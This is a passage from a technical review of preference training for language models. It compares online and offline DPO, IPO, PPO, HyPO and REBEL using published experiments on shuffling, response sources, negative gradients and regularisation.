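One is the order of difficulty. Early in an online run, the responses being compared are of roughly SFT quality. Later ones are stronger and may be harder to tell apart. Shuffling removes this progression. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that order can matter even when all the data are fixed. Dividing the pairs into stages at random gave an average score of 8.08, compared with 8.15 for ordinary DPO. Arranging the stages by difficulty raised the random-stage score by 0.20, and adding a second measure of difficulty raised it by another 0.20.

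The other is which responses the policy trains on last. An online run ends with responses from a strong policy, while a shuffled run ends with a mixture from all of training. Tang and colleagues raise the possibility that weak responses from early in training end up late in the shuffled sequence and undo some of the learning.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that the final data matter a lot under a different loss. The researchers saved the responses from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, then trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate all of them, whether right or wrong. Copies trained on the responses in their original order closely followed the original run's learning curve, while those trained on them in shuffled order levelled off below it.

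With the responses in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, close to the final score of the original run. It then fell back to about 57% as the model reached older responses. At each point, the model performed roughly as well as the policy whose responses it was imitating.

Repeatedly training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the last batch alone also brought it to within one percentage point of the original run's final performance on three benchmarks. That batch came from a policy that had already trained for nearly 1,000 steps, so its responses were not fresh for the starting model. Shuffling can therefore hurt even when fresh responses aren't needed, so a drop after shuffling does not prove that a loss of freshness caused it.

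This evidence applies only partly to IPO, which learns by contrasting two responses rather than imitating either. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the original reinforcement learning updates, which also make some responses more likely and others less likely, accuracy rose at first but fell to nearly zero by step 100, even with the data in order. They show that once the new policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, part of the update pushes the two further apart. Tang and colleagues' ordered replay was much more stable, which they attribute partly to the regularisation towards the SFT model.

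A cleaner test would save the data from a second online run with different random samples, then train a policy on them in their original order. The data would still progress from easy to hard and end with strong responses, but they would come from another policy. Tang and colleagues provide only weak evidence of what would happen. In their early attempts at exact replay, losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. But they don't report how well those policies performed, and their results with mild shuffling suggest that a small mismatch doesn't necessarily lower the win rate.

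### Better responses and better classification

The second explanation is that the fixed pairs contain poor responses. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs generated by the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labeled the new pairs with the gold model. Offline training on this dataset improved only slightly on the SFT model, even with 20,000 steps and a tuned learning rate.

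This result conflicts with the theory behind IPO. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the data and $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ the probability that response $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. The ideal solution is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Tang and colleagues interpret this as one step of improvement over $\mu$, but the trained policy performed far worse than $\mu$. They suggest that the theory fails because it assumes that $\mu$ gives every response some probability, whereas a real dataset covers only a few. The policy learns which of two excellent responses is better but gets no information about the mediocre ones it writes.

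Both responses in each pair came from the same policy, so they may also have differed too little. Pan and colleagues obtained large gains from improving the preferred responses when the rejected ones were much worse. The experiment is therefore evidence that better responses alone aren't enough, but weaker evidence that response quality doesn't matter.

The third explanation is that the proxy is a better classifier than an offline policy, and that online training works better for this reason. The first claim holds. A policy can act as a classifier by picking the response with the higher implicit reward. Offline policies reached at most about 70% accuracy, compared with 70% to 90% for the proxies on their training data. The proxies also remained more accurate on responses from the online run, although their accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the pairs they were trained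 on.

The second part had less support. Among offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Online policies classified the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time, yet generated better responses. Improving an offline policy's classification accuracy is therefore unlikely to improve its responses much.

One reason is that the loss depends only on the margin. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 15. The margin then reaches its target of 5 even though both responses have become less likely, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the fixed pairs became less likely in every kind of run, most of all in the offline ones. In an online run, the policy would soon sample the responses that had gained probability,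 and the proxy would evaluate them.

The experiment never varied the proxy's accuracy, so it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. The proxy takes both responses as input together, while a policy scores each one separately, so the proxy can represent preferences that separate scores cannot. This difference matters for the objection that on-policy samples add no information about preferences, because that objection assumes the policy and the reward model can represent the same functions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model scoring one response at a time would have been a better control.

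### When shuffled data works as well as fresh data

The fourth explanation blames the contrastive loss, which raises one response relative to another. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a best-of-2 loss, which simply imitates the better response in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Bo2}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Online training still beat training on the original fixed pairs on two of three tasks. On Chatbot Arena, the two performed about equally, with offline training slightly ahead at high KL divergence. The contrastive loss is therefore not the only cause of the gap.

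With the best-of-2 loss, unlike before, policies trained on the shuffled data matched the online policies across the full range of KL divergence tested. Coverage could account for the entire gap in this case, and the order in which the responses arrived made no visible difference. The need for fresh responses seems to depend on the loss.

Sheng and colleagues did find that shuffling hurt performance under an imitation loss, but their models imitated wrong answers as well as right ones. Their policy had also improved greatly over the run, so the early and late responses differed more. If best-of-2 training changes the policy only a little, a shuffled dataset stays close to on-policy throughout, so shuffling should do little harm.

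The fifth explanation is that the policies were too small. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the proxy at 770 million. For each arm and size, they divided the 90th-percentile win rate across all runs by the online arm's figure. The gap between shuffled and online data narrowed considerably with size on two of three tasks, and the trend for Chatbot Arena was unclear. The gap between the original fixed pairs and online data also narrowed, but more slowly.

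Larger policies may therefore depend less on training on their own latest responses, which would weaken the case for on-policy sampling in the models where it takes the most compute. But as model size increased, Tang and colleagues also cut the batch size from 32 to 16 and then 8, and shortened the runs, to save compute. A shorter run gives the policy less time to change, so its early and late responses are more alike and shuffling them reduces performance less at any size. The small proxy may also have limited the online arm's performance at the larger sizes.

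### Which fixed pairs work best?

In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues tested which property makes a fixed dataset useful. They built pairs of responses from the SFT model and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps, and used the gold model to label all the pairs. They used the original pairs to approximate two responses from the SFT model, because that model had trained on both responses in every pair.

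| Sources of the two responses | Close to the SFT model | Difference in quality | Offline results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and SFT (original pairs) | both | smaller | among the best |
| SFT and step 800 | one | larger | among the best |
| step 800 and step 4,000 | neither | larger | worse |
| step 4,000 and step 4,000 | neither | smaller | worse |

A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help when both were far from the SFT model. Including at least one response from the SFT model helped, even though such pairs contain weaker responses on average. The better of the top two datasets varied by task. Tang and colleagues suggest that pairs close to the SFT model are on-policy when training begins, so they support at least one good step of improvement, as in the early part of an online run.

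Offline training therefore had an unusually favourable start in all these experiments. Developers often train on pairs written by entirely different models, which could put offline training at a larger disadvantage.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments with such pairs do not show a consistent disadvantage. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two Llama 3.1 models with DPO, either on existing responses from other models or on responses sampled from the starting model (on-policy). The same reward model labelled both kinds. Across both starting models and two sets of prompts, the models trained on on-policy pairs scored an average of only 0.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

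The effect varied by task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs did better by 5.7 points on maths prompts and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. This could help explain Tang and colleagues' result on Chatbot Arena, where many prompts are open-ended. An equal mixture of the two kinds of pair beat on-policy pairs alone by an average of 4.4 points, which suggests that the model's own responses lack useful variety.

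Li and Khashabi sampled their on-policy pairs from the starting model and did not resample them during training. Like Tang and colleagues' final experiment, theirs tests the effect of using responses close to the SFT model's, not whether responses need to be resampled as the model changes.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO for two rounds of training, so the on-policy pairs in the second round come from an updated model. One preference model labels both the UltraFeedback responses and the policy's own. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

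| Training pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| on-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| fixed, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama 3 benefited more from its own responses than from fixed pairs in every comparison, and it scored 44.5 after two on-policy rounds. Phi-2 did better with fixed pairs. Zephyr also did better with fixed pairs in the first round, but a second round then added 12.5 points with on-policy pairs and 3.0 with fixed pairs. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later high-quality ones to refine its behaviour.

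A simpler explanation is that a weak model rarely writes a response worth preferring. *InCo-DPO* (2025) supports this. Mistral-Base, a model with little prior post-training, learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, learned more from their own pairs. Pairs from a strong model can therefore work well, at least when the learner is weak, although Tang and colleagues found otherwise with pairs from their final policy.

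On-policy responses also need a labeller that can judge them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled pairs for a 3-billion-parameter policy. Offline training consistently worked better than online training, which the paper attributes to on-policy responses being unlike those the labeller had learned from. The declining accuracy of Tang and colleagues' proxies is a milder form of the same problem.

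On the theoretical side, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a reason why repeated sampling should help. They measure coverage by a number $C$, which is small when the sampled responses reveal a lot about the best policy. Each round of on-policy DPO improves the policy, the better policy has better coverage, and the next round's pairs are therefore more informative. For a simplified class of policies, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly

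$$C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ pairs on-policy, but at least about } \ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ pairs offline}$$

in the worst case. With an error of 0.1 and constants ignored, that is 2.3$C$ pairs against 100$C$.

This theory assumes that every new pair is labeled according to the true preferences, whereas Tang and colleagues' proxy was trained only on the original data. It also cannot explain their shuffling result, because Kim and colleagues' algorithm finds the exact minimum of the loss in each round, and for a pooled dataset that minimum is the same in any order. If shuffling the same pairs makes a policy worse, the cause must be how gradient descent processes them in sequence.

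## Crossing the loss function with the source of responses

Shuffling the data from an online run removed most of its advantage under the IPO loss but did no visible harm under the best-of-2 loss. An experiment that varies only the source of the responses therefore measures its effect for one loss, and another loss may give a different answer. A grid that pairs each loss with each source shows how the two choices combine. With two losses, A and B, and a final score $S$ for each arm, the interaction is

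$$I = \big(S_{A,\,\text{fresh}} - S_{A,\,\text{fixed}}\big) - \big(S_{B,\,\text{fresh}} - S_{B,\,\text{fixed}}\big)$$

If $I$ is zero, the effects of loss and source are additive. Offline DPO and PPO are at opposite corners of the grid, and online DPO is at a third. Measuring the interaction would also require the fourth corner, PPO's loss on fixed responses, which PPO is not designed for.

### Sampling, reuse and the negative gradient

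Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sort training methods by whether they use on-policy sampling and by two further properties:

- Sample reuse: the method makes more than one update on each response it samples.
- Negative gradient: the method actively pushes down the probability of some responses.

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the negative gradient is the second term of the update

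$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\big[c_1 \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - c_2 \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are never negative. In DPO they are equal. In a loss that only imitates good responses, $c_2$ is zero, and bad responses become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. PPO has a negative gradient too, since it makes responses with a negative advantage less likely.

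| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| Online RWR, online best-of-N | yes | yes | no |
| DPO, IPO | no | – | yes |
| Pref-FT, offline RWR, offline best-of-N | no | – | no |

REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains the model to imitate every response, giving more weight to responses with higher rewards. Best-of-N training trains it to imitate the highest-scoring of N responses, and Pref-FT trains it to imitate the preferred response in each fixed pair.

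DPO and PPO both have a negative gradient, so that alone cannot explain the gap between them. The negative gradient could still change how much a method gains from on-policy sampling.

### Where the best responses lie

Tajwar and colleagues expected on-policy sampling to matter most when the SFT model rarely writes the best responses. They first tested this on a bandit problem, a simplified task in which the policy gives one response and receives its true reward, with no reward model. A response consists of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average over its tokens $a$ of

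$$R(a) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-c}{10}\right)^2\right)$$

The peak $c$ is at token 20 in one version and token 70 in the other. The starting policy samples low-numbered tokens more often, with token 20 about eight times as likely as token 70. If it samples tokens independently, ten 70s in a row are about a billion times less likely than ten 20s.

Three further tasks use a language model and a reward that depends only on the length of the response:

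| Task | Best length | Common in the SFT model's responses? | Common in the preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | 203, the average | yes | yes |
| Min Length | 0 | no | no |
| Skew Length | 0 | no | yes |

For Skew Length, Tajwar and colleagues shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data and left the other 5% as the SFT model wrote them. They did not test the remaining combination, in which the SFT model often writes the best responses but the preference data rarely include them.

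They varied freshness by changing how many responses PPO collected at a time, from 64 to 256, while each update still used 64. With larger collections, the later updates used older responses. The older responses slowed PPO on Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference on Mode Length. In the bandit, too, older responses did much more harm when the peak was at token 70.

Reusing responses for more than one update was less harmful. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per response as with one. Online best-of-N improved with a second update but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping, which drops a response from the update once its probability has changed too much.

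The next table gives the final results for the three tasks with a distant peak. The highest possible bandit reward is 1, and shorter responses are better in the other two columns. The contrastive loss is IPO in the bandit and DPO in the other two tasks.

| Training | Bandit, peak at token 70 | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
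| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Among the methods that use fresh responses, online DPO or IPO beats RWR on every task. Fresh responses improve the contrastive loss on the bandit and Skew Length. On Min Length, offline DPO reaches the same length as online DPO but takes 1.3 hours instead of 0.4. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling and the negative gradient have complementary benefits.

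The fourth combination, imitation of fixed responses, appears only in their plots. In these, offline DPO beats Pref-FT and offline RWR on Min Length and Skew Length, while all three perform about equally on Mode Length. So the negative gradient, like fresh responses, matters most when the peak is far from the SFT model.

RWR and DPO differ in more than the negative gradient, but one bandit experiment isolates its effect. Offline best-of-N performed much better and closed its gap to IPO when its loss included a term that lowers the probability of the responses that were not the best.

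The comparison between PPO and DPO is less secure. PPO's average of 20.5 on Min Length has a spread of 25.4, and offline DPO's average of 11.8 on Skew Length has a spread of 14.0. The tuning also favoured DPO, which was tried with five learning rates and four values of $\beta$, while PPO was tried with five learning rates and only one initial KL penalty. That penalty matters here because the best policy is very far from the SFT model, so DPO's weak regularisation, usually a disadvantage, may help.

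### Reaching responses outside the data

Offline DPO's success on Min Length seems surprising, since very short responses were rare in its training pairs. Song and colleagues show how DPO can favour a response absent from its training data. In their example, the policy's features place three responses at equal distances along a line. The preference data contain only the middle response and the one at the worse end.

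Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 1/3 for each response, and training raises the log-probability of the middle response to 2 above that of the worse one. Because the features lie on a line, the log-probability of the unseen response must then be 2 above that of the middle one. The probabilities become about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Both responses in the data have become less likely, and the best response, which is not in the data, has become more likely.

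This extrapolation works on Min Length because a shorter response is always better, so the trend in the data continues beyond the data. If quality peaked just outside the data and then fell, the same extrapolation would carry the policy past the best responses.

Language models show the same shift in probability. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on AlpacaFarm, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, perhaps because the responses in each pair differed more. The negative gradient thus frees up probability without determining which responses gain it.

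Tajwar and colleagues also offer a theory of why these methods move probability quickly. On-policy methods minimise the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal policy, while imitation of fixed responses minimises it in the opposite direction. For two responses with the same current probability $p$ and ideal probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, one step of size $\eta$ changes the gap between their log-probabilities by

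$$\eta\,p\,\log\frac{q_1}{q_2} \ \text{ on-policy, and by } \ \eta\,(q_1 - q_2) \ \text{ with imitation}$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 0.5 and $q_2$ is 0.01. If $p$ is 0.3, the on-policy change is 1.17$\eta$ and the imitation change is 0.49$\eta$. But if $p$ is 0.01, the on-policy change is 0.04$\eta$. The theory explains how on-policy training quickly sorts the responses a policy already produces, but not how it discovers rare ones. The calculation gives each response its own parameter, so it omits the generalisation between similar responses that lets a policy move gradually towards a distant peak.

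The full-scale experiments support each effect separately. With Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, fresher responses gave higher gold rewards for both RWR and REINFORCE. On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, offline DPO improved on the starting model much more than Pref-FT did. These runs vary one property at a time, so the evidence that the effects add to each other comes from the bandit and length tasks.

### Splitting the gap between DPO and PPO

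*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tests three combinations of loss function and response source, using 50,000 preference pairs in each arm. One arm is offline DPO. The other two, online DPO and PPO, use a reward model trained on the same pairs and then kept fixed.

An exact formula gives the true reward in each of their four tasks:

- Unique Nouns counts the different nouns in a 50-token response.
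- Word Collector counts how many of 30 common words appear in a response of about 50 words.
- Contrastive Distillation rewards text that a 1.3-billion-parameter model finds much more likely than a 125-million-parameter model does.
- Math Expressions asks for the step-by-step solution to an arithmetic problem and subtracts a point for each edit needed to correct it.

In this table, the fifth column is online DPO's score minus offline DPO's, and the last is PPO's minus online DPO's.

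| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO | Effect of fresh, relabelled responses | Effect of switching to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 12 | 33.2 | 24.9 | +21.2 | −8.3 |
| Word Collector | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.20 | +0.14 | −0.42 |
| Math Expressions | −17.1 | −3.5 | −13.2 | +13.6 | −9.7 |

Fresh responses improve DPO on all four tasks, but switching from online DPO to PPO lowers performance. On Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, this drop is larger than the gain from fresh responses, so PPO does worse than offline DPO. Without the online DPO arm, that result would suggest that fresh responses don't help on these two tasks. Even where PPO beats offline DPO, it keeps only part of the gain from fresh responses.

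Better labels cannot explain online DPO's lead over offline DPO. Offline DPO trained on fixed pairs labelled with the true reward, while online DPO trained on fresh pairs labelled by a reward model that makes mistakes. However, the online arms also had a supply of new responses, so the design does not separate the effect of fresh responses from that of a larger and more varied training set.

PPO's poorer results may reflect this set-up more than PPO in general. Three of the tasks used a model with only 125 million parameters. The table also gives one figure per arm with no measure of variation, so PPO's deficit of 0.2 against offline DPO on Word Collector means little. Singhal and colleagues found PPO less stable than the DPO loss, and Xu and colleagues had shown how much poor settings can worsen PPO's performance.

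The fixed reward model was another limitation. During online DPO, its accuracy on the policy's latest responses generally fell, most on Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points was no better than chance. Such errors might harm PPO more, because it learns from the size of the score as well as the ranking. But PPO beat offline DPO on Math Expressions and lost to it on Contrastive Distillation, so the fall in accuracy doesn't predict where PPO fails.

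### Fresh responses without labels

Fresh responses can also serve only to measure drift, as they do in HyPO, the hybrid method of Song and colleagues. HyPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added penalty. No reward model or judge sees the new responses, so HyPO gains no new information about which responses are better. Any improvement over DPO must come from the penalty.

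The reason for adding it is that a bounded reward limits how far the ideal PPO policy can drift. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, that policy must do at least as well on PPO's objective as the reference model, which incurs no penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

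With $R$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 0.05, for example, the KL divergence cannot exceed 80. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is unbounded.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They did not run PPO themselves, but refer to the results in *REBEL* (2024), which introduces a reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name. The table combines the two sets of results, both averaged over three seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and win rates are percentages.

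| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, HyPO's baseline | 42.2 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| DPO, REBEL's baseline | 42.7 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 29.3 | 67.4 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 32.6 | 70.2 | 29.0 |

HyPO raises the win rate by 4.3 points for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 6.1 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. These gains close 45% and 27% of the gap between HyPO's own baseline and the PPO results. They equal 47% and 45% of the gap between DPO and PPO in the REBEL experiments.

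These percentages are rough, since the two DPO baselines at 2.8 billion parameters differ by 9.3 points, which is more than HyPO's gain. HyPO also scores below the stronger baseline at that size. It ends at a lower KL divergence than its own baseline, but a DPO run with a larger $\beta$ or fewer steps might also drift less. Comparing the win rates at equal KL divergence would show whether sampling from the policy makes the penalty more effective.

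The REBEL experiments suggest that drift matters more for the larger model. With that model, offline DPO and PPO reach almost the same average reward-model score (2.40 and 2.37), but DPO's KL divergence is more than twice as high and its win rate is 13.7 points lower. With the smaller model, the two policies drift equally far, but DPO's win rate is 9.0 points lower. Weak regularisation could therefore explain much of the gap in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

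HyPO also did better than DPO in a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. Both methods trained only the last four layers.

### Why the answer depends on the task

Tajwar, Singhal, Song and their colleagues all improved on offline DPO by adding responses from the current policy, although on Min Length the improvement was only in speed. They used those responses differently, so their results do not all support the same explanation. HyPO shows that better regularisation alone can help. Online DPO also gains from regularisation on its own responses, so its larger improvements may come from both regularisation and new labels.

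Switching from online DPO to PPO has a less consistent effect. It lowered performance on all four of Singhal and colleagues' tasks and both of Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks. In the *REBEL* experiments, PPO beat iterative DPO by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 4.3 with the larger one. Replacing offline DPO with iterative DPO added 4.5 and 9.4 points respectively, but that step also changed the training dataset.

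Comparing REBEL with iterative DPO is a closer test of the loss, because both methods compare two fresh responses and use the same reward model. REBEL trains the policy to match the size of the reward difference, while iterative DPO uses only which reward is higher. Switching to REBEL's loss added 7.9 points with the smaller model and 7.1 with the larger one, so some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may come from information that a preference label omits.

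Tasks that reward length or noun count suit online DPO because the policy only has to keep moving in one direction, so the ranking of responses provides most of the useful information. They also reward extreme drift, which a KL penalty discourages. In summarisation, a policy can move too far, and the size of a quality difference may matter more. The synthetic tasks are therefore a poor guide to which loss works better in ordinary preference training.

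The starting model also matters. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 learned more from its own responses than from fixed pairs, while the weaker Zephyr at first learned more from fixed pairs. Zephyr's result seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh responses most useful when the SFT model was far from the best responses.

The two results are compatible if fresh responses help only when they include examples of how to improve. On Min Length, some of the policy's responses are always shorter than others, so every batch includes such examples. A weak chat model's own responses may not include any. PPO may have the same limitation, which could explain why it failed to improve Xu and colleagues' smallest Code Llama on introductory problems.

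## Same optimiser, with and without a reward model

Training on fresh responses improved DPO even when the reward model that labelled them had been trained only on the pairs used for offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues treat this as a puzzle because such a reward model adds no new human judgements. Their equivalence theorem implies that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first should not change the final policy. To find the condition that fails in practice, they run the DPO loss with and without a reward model.

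### Why a reward model should make no difference

The proof distinguishes two kinds of reward model. A global reward model reads the whole response and outputs one score, like the reward models used with PPO. A local reward model is a policy that doubles as a scorer. Its score is the log-probability of the response, added up token by token:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{h} \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})$$

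Here $y_h$ is the token in position $h$ and $y_{<h}$ are the tokens before it. DPO also trains a local scorer, but it compares each log-probability with the reference model's.

The simplest case leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Suppose training a policy directly on the preference pairs gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A global reward model that can represent the same functions, trained with the same loss on the same pairs, would learn scores of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, the logarithms of those probabilities. The best policy for these scores gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's score. The probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so reinforcement learning produces the same policy as direct training.

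The same holds with a reference model, provided the policy network can represent the best policies. The theorem applies to any amount and variety of preference data, so a small or narrow dataset alone can't cause a performance gap between the two pipelines. If a gap appears, either the optimisation is not exact or the networks don't represent the functions that the theorem requires.

The version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, proves that the two pipelines share the same set of best solutions. That set can be large because limited data constrain the scores of only a few responses, as in Xu and colleagues' example with three responses. Two training procedures could therefore reach different solutions in the set, and one could generalise better without contradicting the theorem.

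### The experiment

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT, they trained the offline arm with the DPO loss for one pass over 92,900 preference pairs. For the online arm, they first trained a global reward model, a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, for one pass over the same pairs. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair for DPO.

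Both arms used the same learning rate, batch size and $\beta$, and a single pass took about 730 updates in each. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts. The win rates are percentages, averaged over three training seeds.

| Training | Passes with the DPO loss | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 1 | 49.7 | 54.9 |
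| Offline DPO, continued | 2 | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 1 | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 2 | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With one pass each, online DPO leads by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one. A win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about two points, so leads this large at both model sizes are unlikely to be chance, but differences of a point or two could be.

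An online pass after an offline one also helps the smaller model, adding 9.6 points compared with 2.5 for a second offline pass. The larger model's result is less clear. Online DPO from the offline policy scores 1.4 points lower than online DPO straight from the SFT model, so the offline pass had no visible benefit.

GPT-4o's judgements could have been biased towards the online policies. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, the researchers therefore also measured each policy's performance on the objective that both pipelines share, which combines fit to the preference data with KL divergence from the reference model. An online round after offline DPO improved this measure too.

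### What changes along with the reward model

Swamy and colleagues state that the arms differ only in their training data. That change involves several others, and the paper's appendix lists more.

The policy generates all its summaries in one batch before training begins, so they become outdated as the policy changes, just as in offline training on the SFT model's own responses. Continual resampling therefore can't explain why the online arm does better here.

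Keeping the best and worst of 25 summaries also widens the score gap within each pair. If the scores for a post follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 25 are 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random summaries. The preferred summary scores about two standard deviations above the policy's average. Pan and colleagues found that better preferred responses improve DPO considerably, and Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap helps up to a point. Some of the online lead may therefore come from the way the pairs are chosen. A control arm in which the reward model labels two random summaries per post would measure how much.

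The loss also differs slightly. The policy samples at a temperature of 0.1, which makes it choose its most likely next token much more often than usual. To match this, the researchers multiply the network's raw token scores by ten when they compute the probabilities for the online loss. They describe this step only for the online arm. The scaling makes the difference in log-probability between any two candidate tokens ten times as large, so the same $\beta$ no longer restrains the policy to the same degree.

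The reference model also differs in the two-pass comparison. Online DPO that starts from the offline policy uses that policy as its new reference, while the second offline pass keeps the SFT model as its reference. The online run can therefore move further from the SFT model for the same penalty.

Online DPO also uses more compute than offline DPO for the same number of policy updates. It first trains a reward model, then generates and scores about 2.3 million summaries for one pass. If the reward model's pass counts as training, the natural comparison is between one pass of online DPO and two passes of offline DPO. This comparison reduces online DPO's lead with the smaller model from 6.4 points to 3.9.

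### Can on-policy samples add information?

Tang and colleagues had concluded from their shuffled-data test that on-policy sampling is essential. Swamy and colleagues object that the samples contain no new information about what people prefer. Let $T$ stand for people's true preferences, $D$ for the preference data and $L$ for the labels that the reward model gives to new responses. The labels depend on the true preferences only through the data, so the data-processing inequality of information theory applies:

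$$I(T;L) \le I(T;D)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The base model's knowledge doesn't get around the limit, since offline DPO starts from the same model. With unlimited computing power, one could calculate the best policy directly from the reward model, without sampling.

The objection is right that the inequality rules out on-policy samples as a source of new preferences, but they could still help training, because a real training run is also limited by how easily gradient descent can use the information it has. A solved Sudoku contains nothing that its clues don't already imply, but it is more useful to someone who needs the answer. Similarly, on-policy samples could spell out what the preference data only imply about the responses a policy actually writes. Swamy and colleagues raise this possibility, also with a Sudoku, and test it by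 training online DPO on more samples.

### Regularisation, optimisation and wider data

Swamy and colleagues accept that weak regularisation contributes to the gap but argue, mostly from existing results, that it cannot be the whole cause. HyPO adds the missing KL penalty to DPO and still falls short of online methods. SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the starting model matters little.

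Their last argument is that a gap remains even though both arms of their own experiment use the same regulariser. This cannot exclude better regularisation as a cause, because DPO's penalty acts only through the responses in the training pairs, and those differ between the arms. The policy being trained wrote the responses in the online arm, while many different models wrote those in the offline arm. The online penalty therefore covers the kind of summary that the policy writes, at least early in training.

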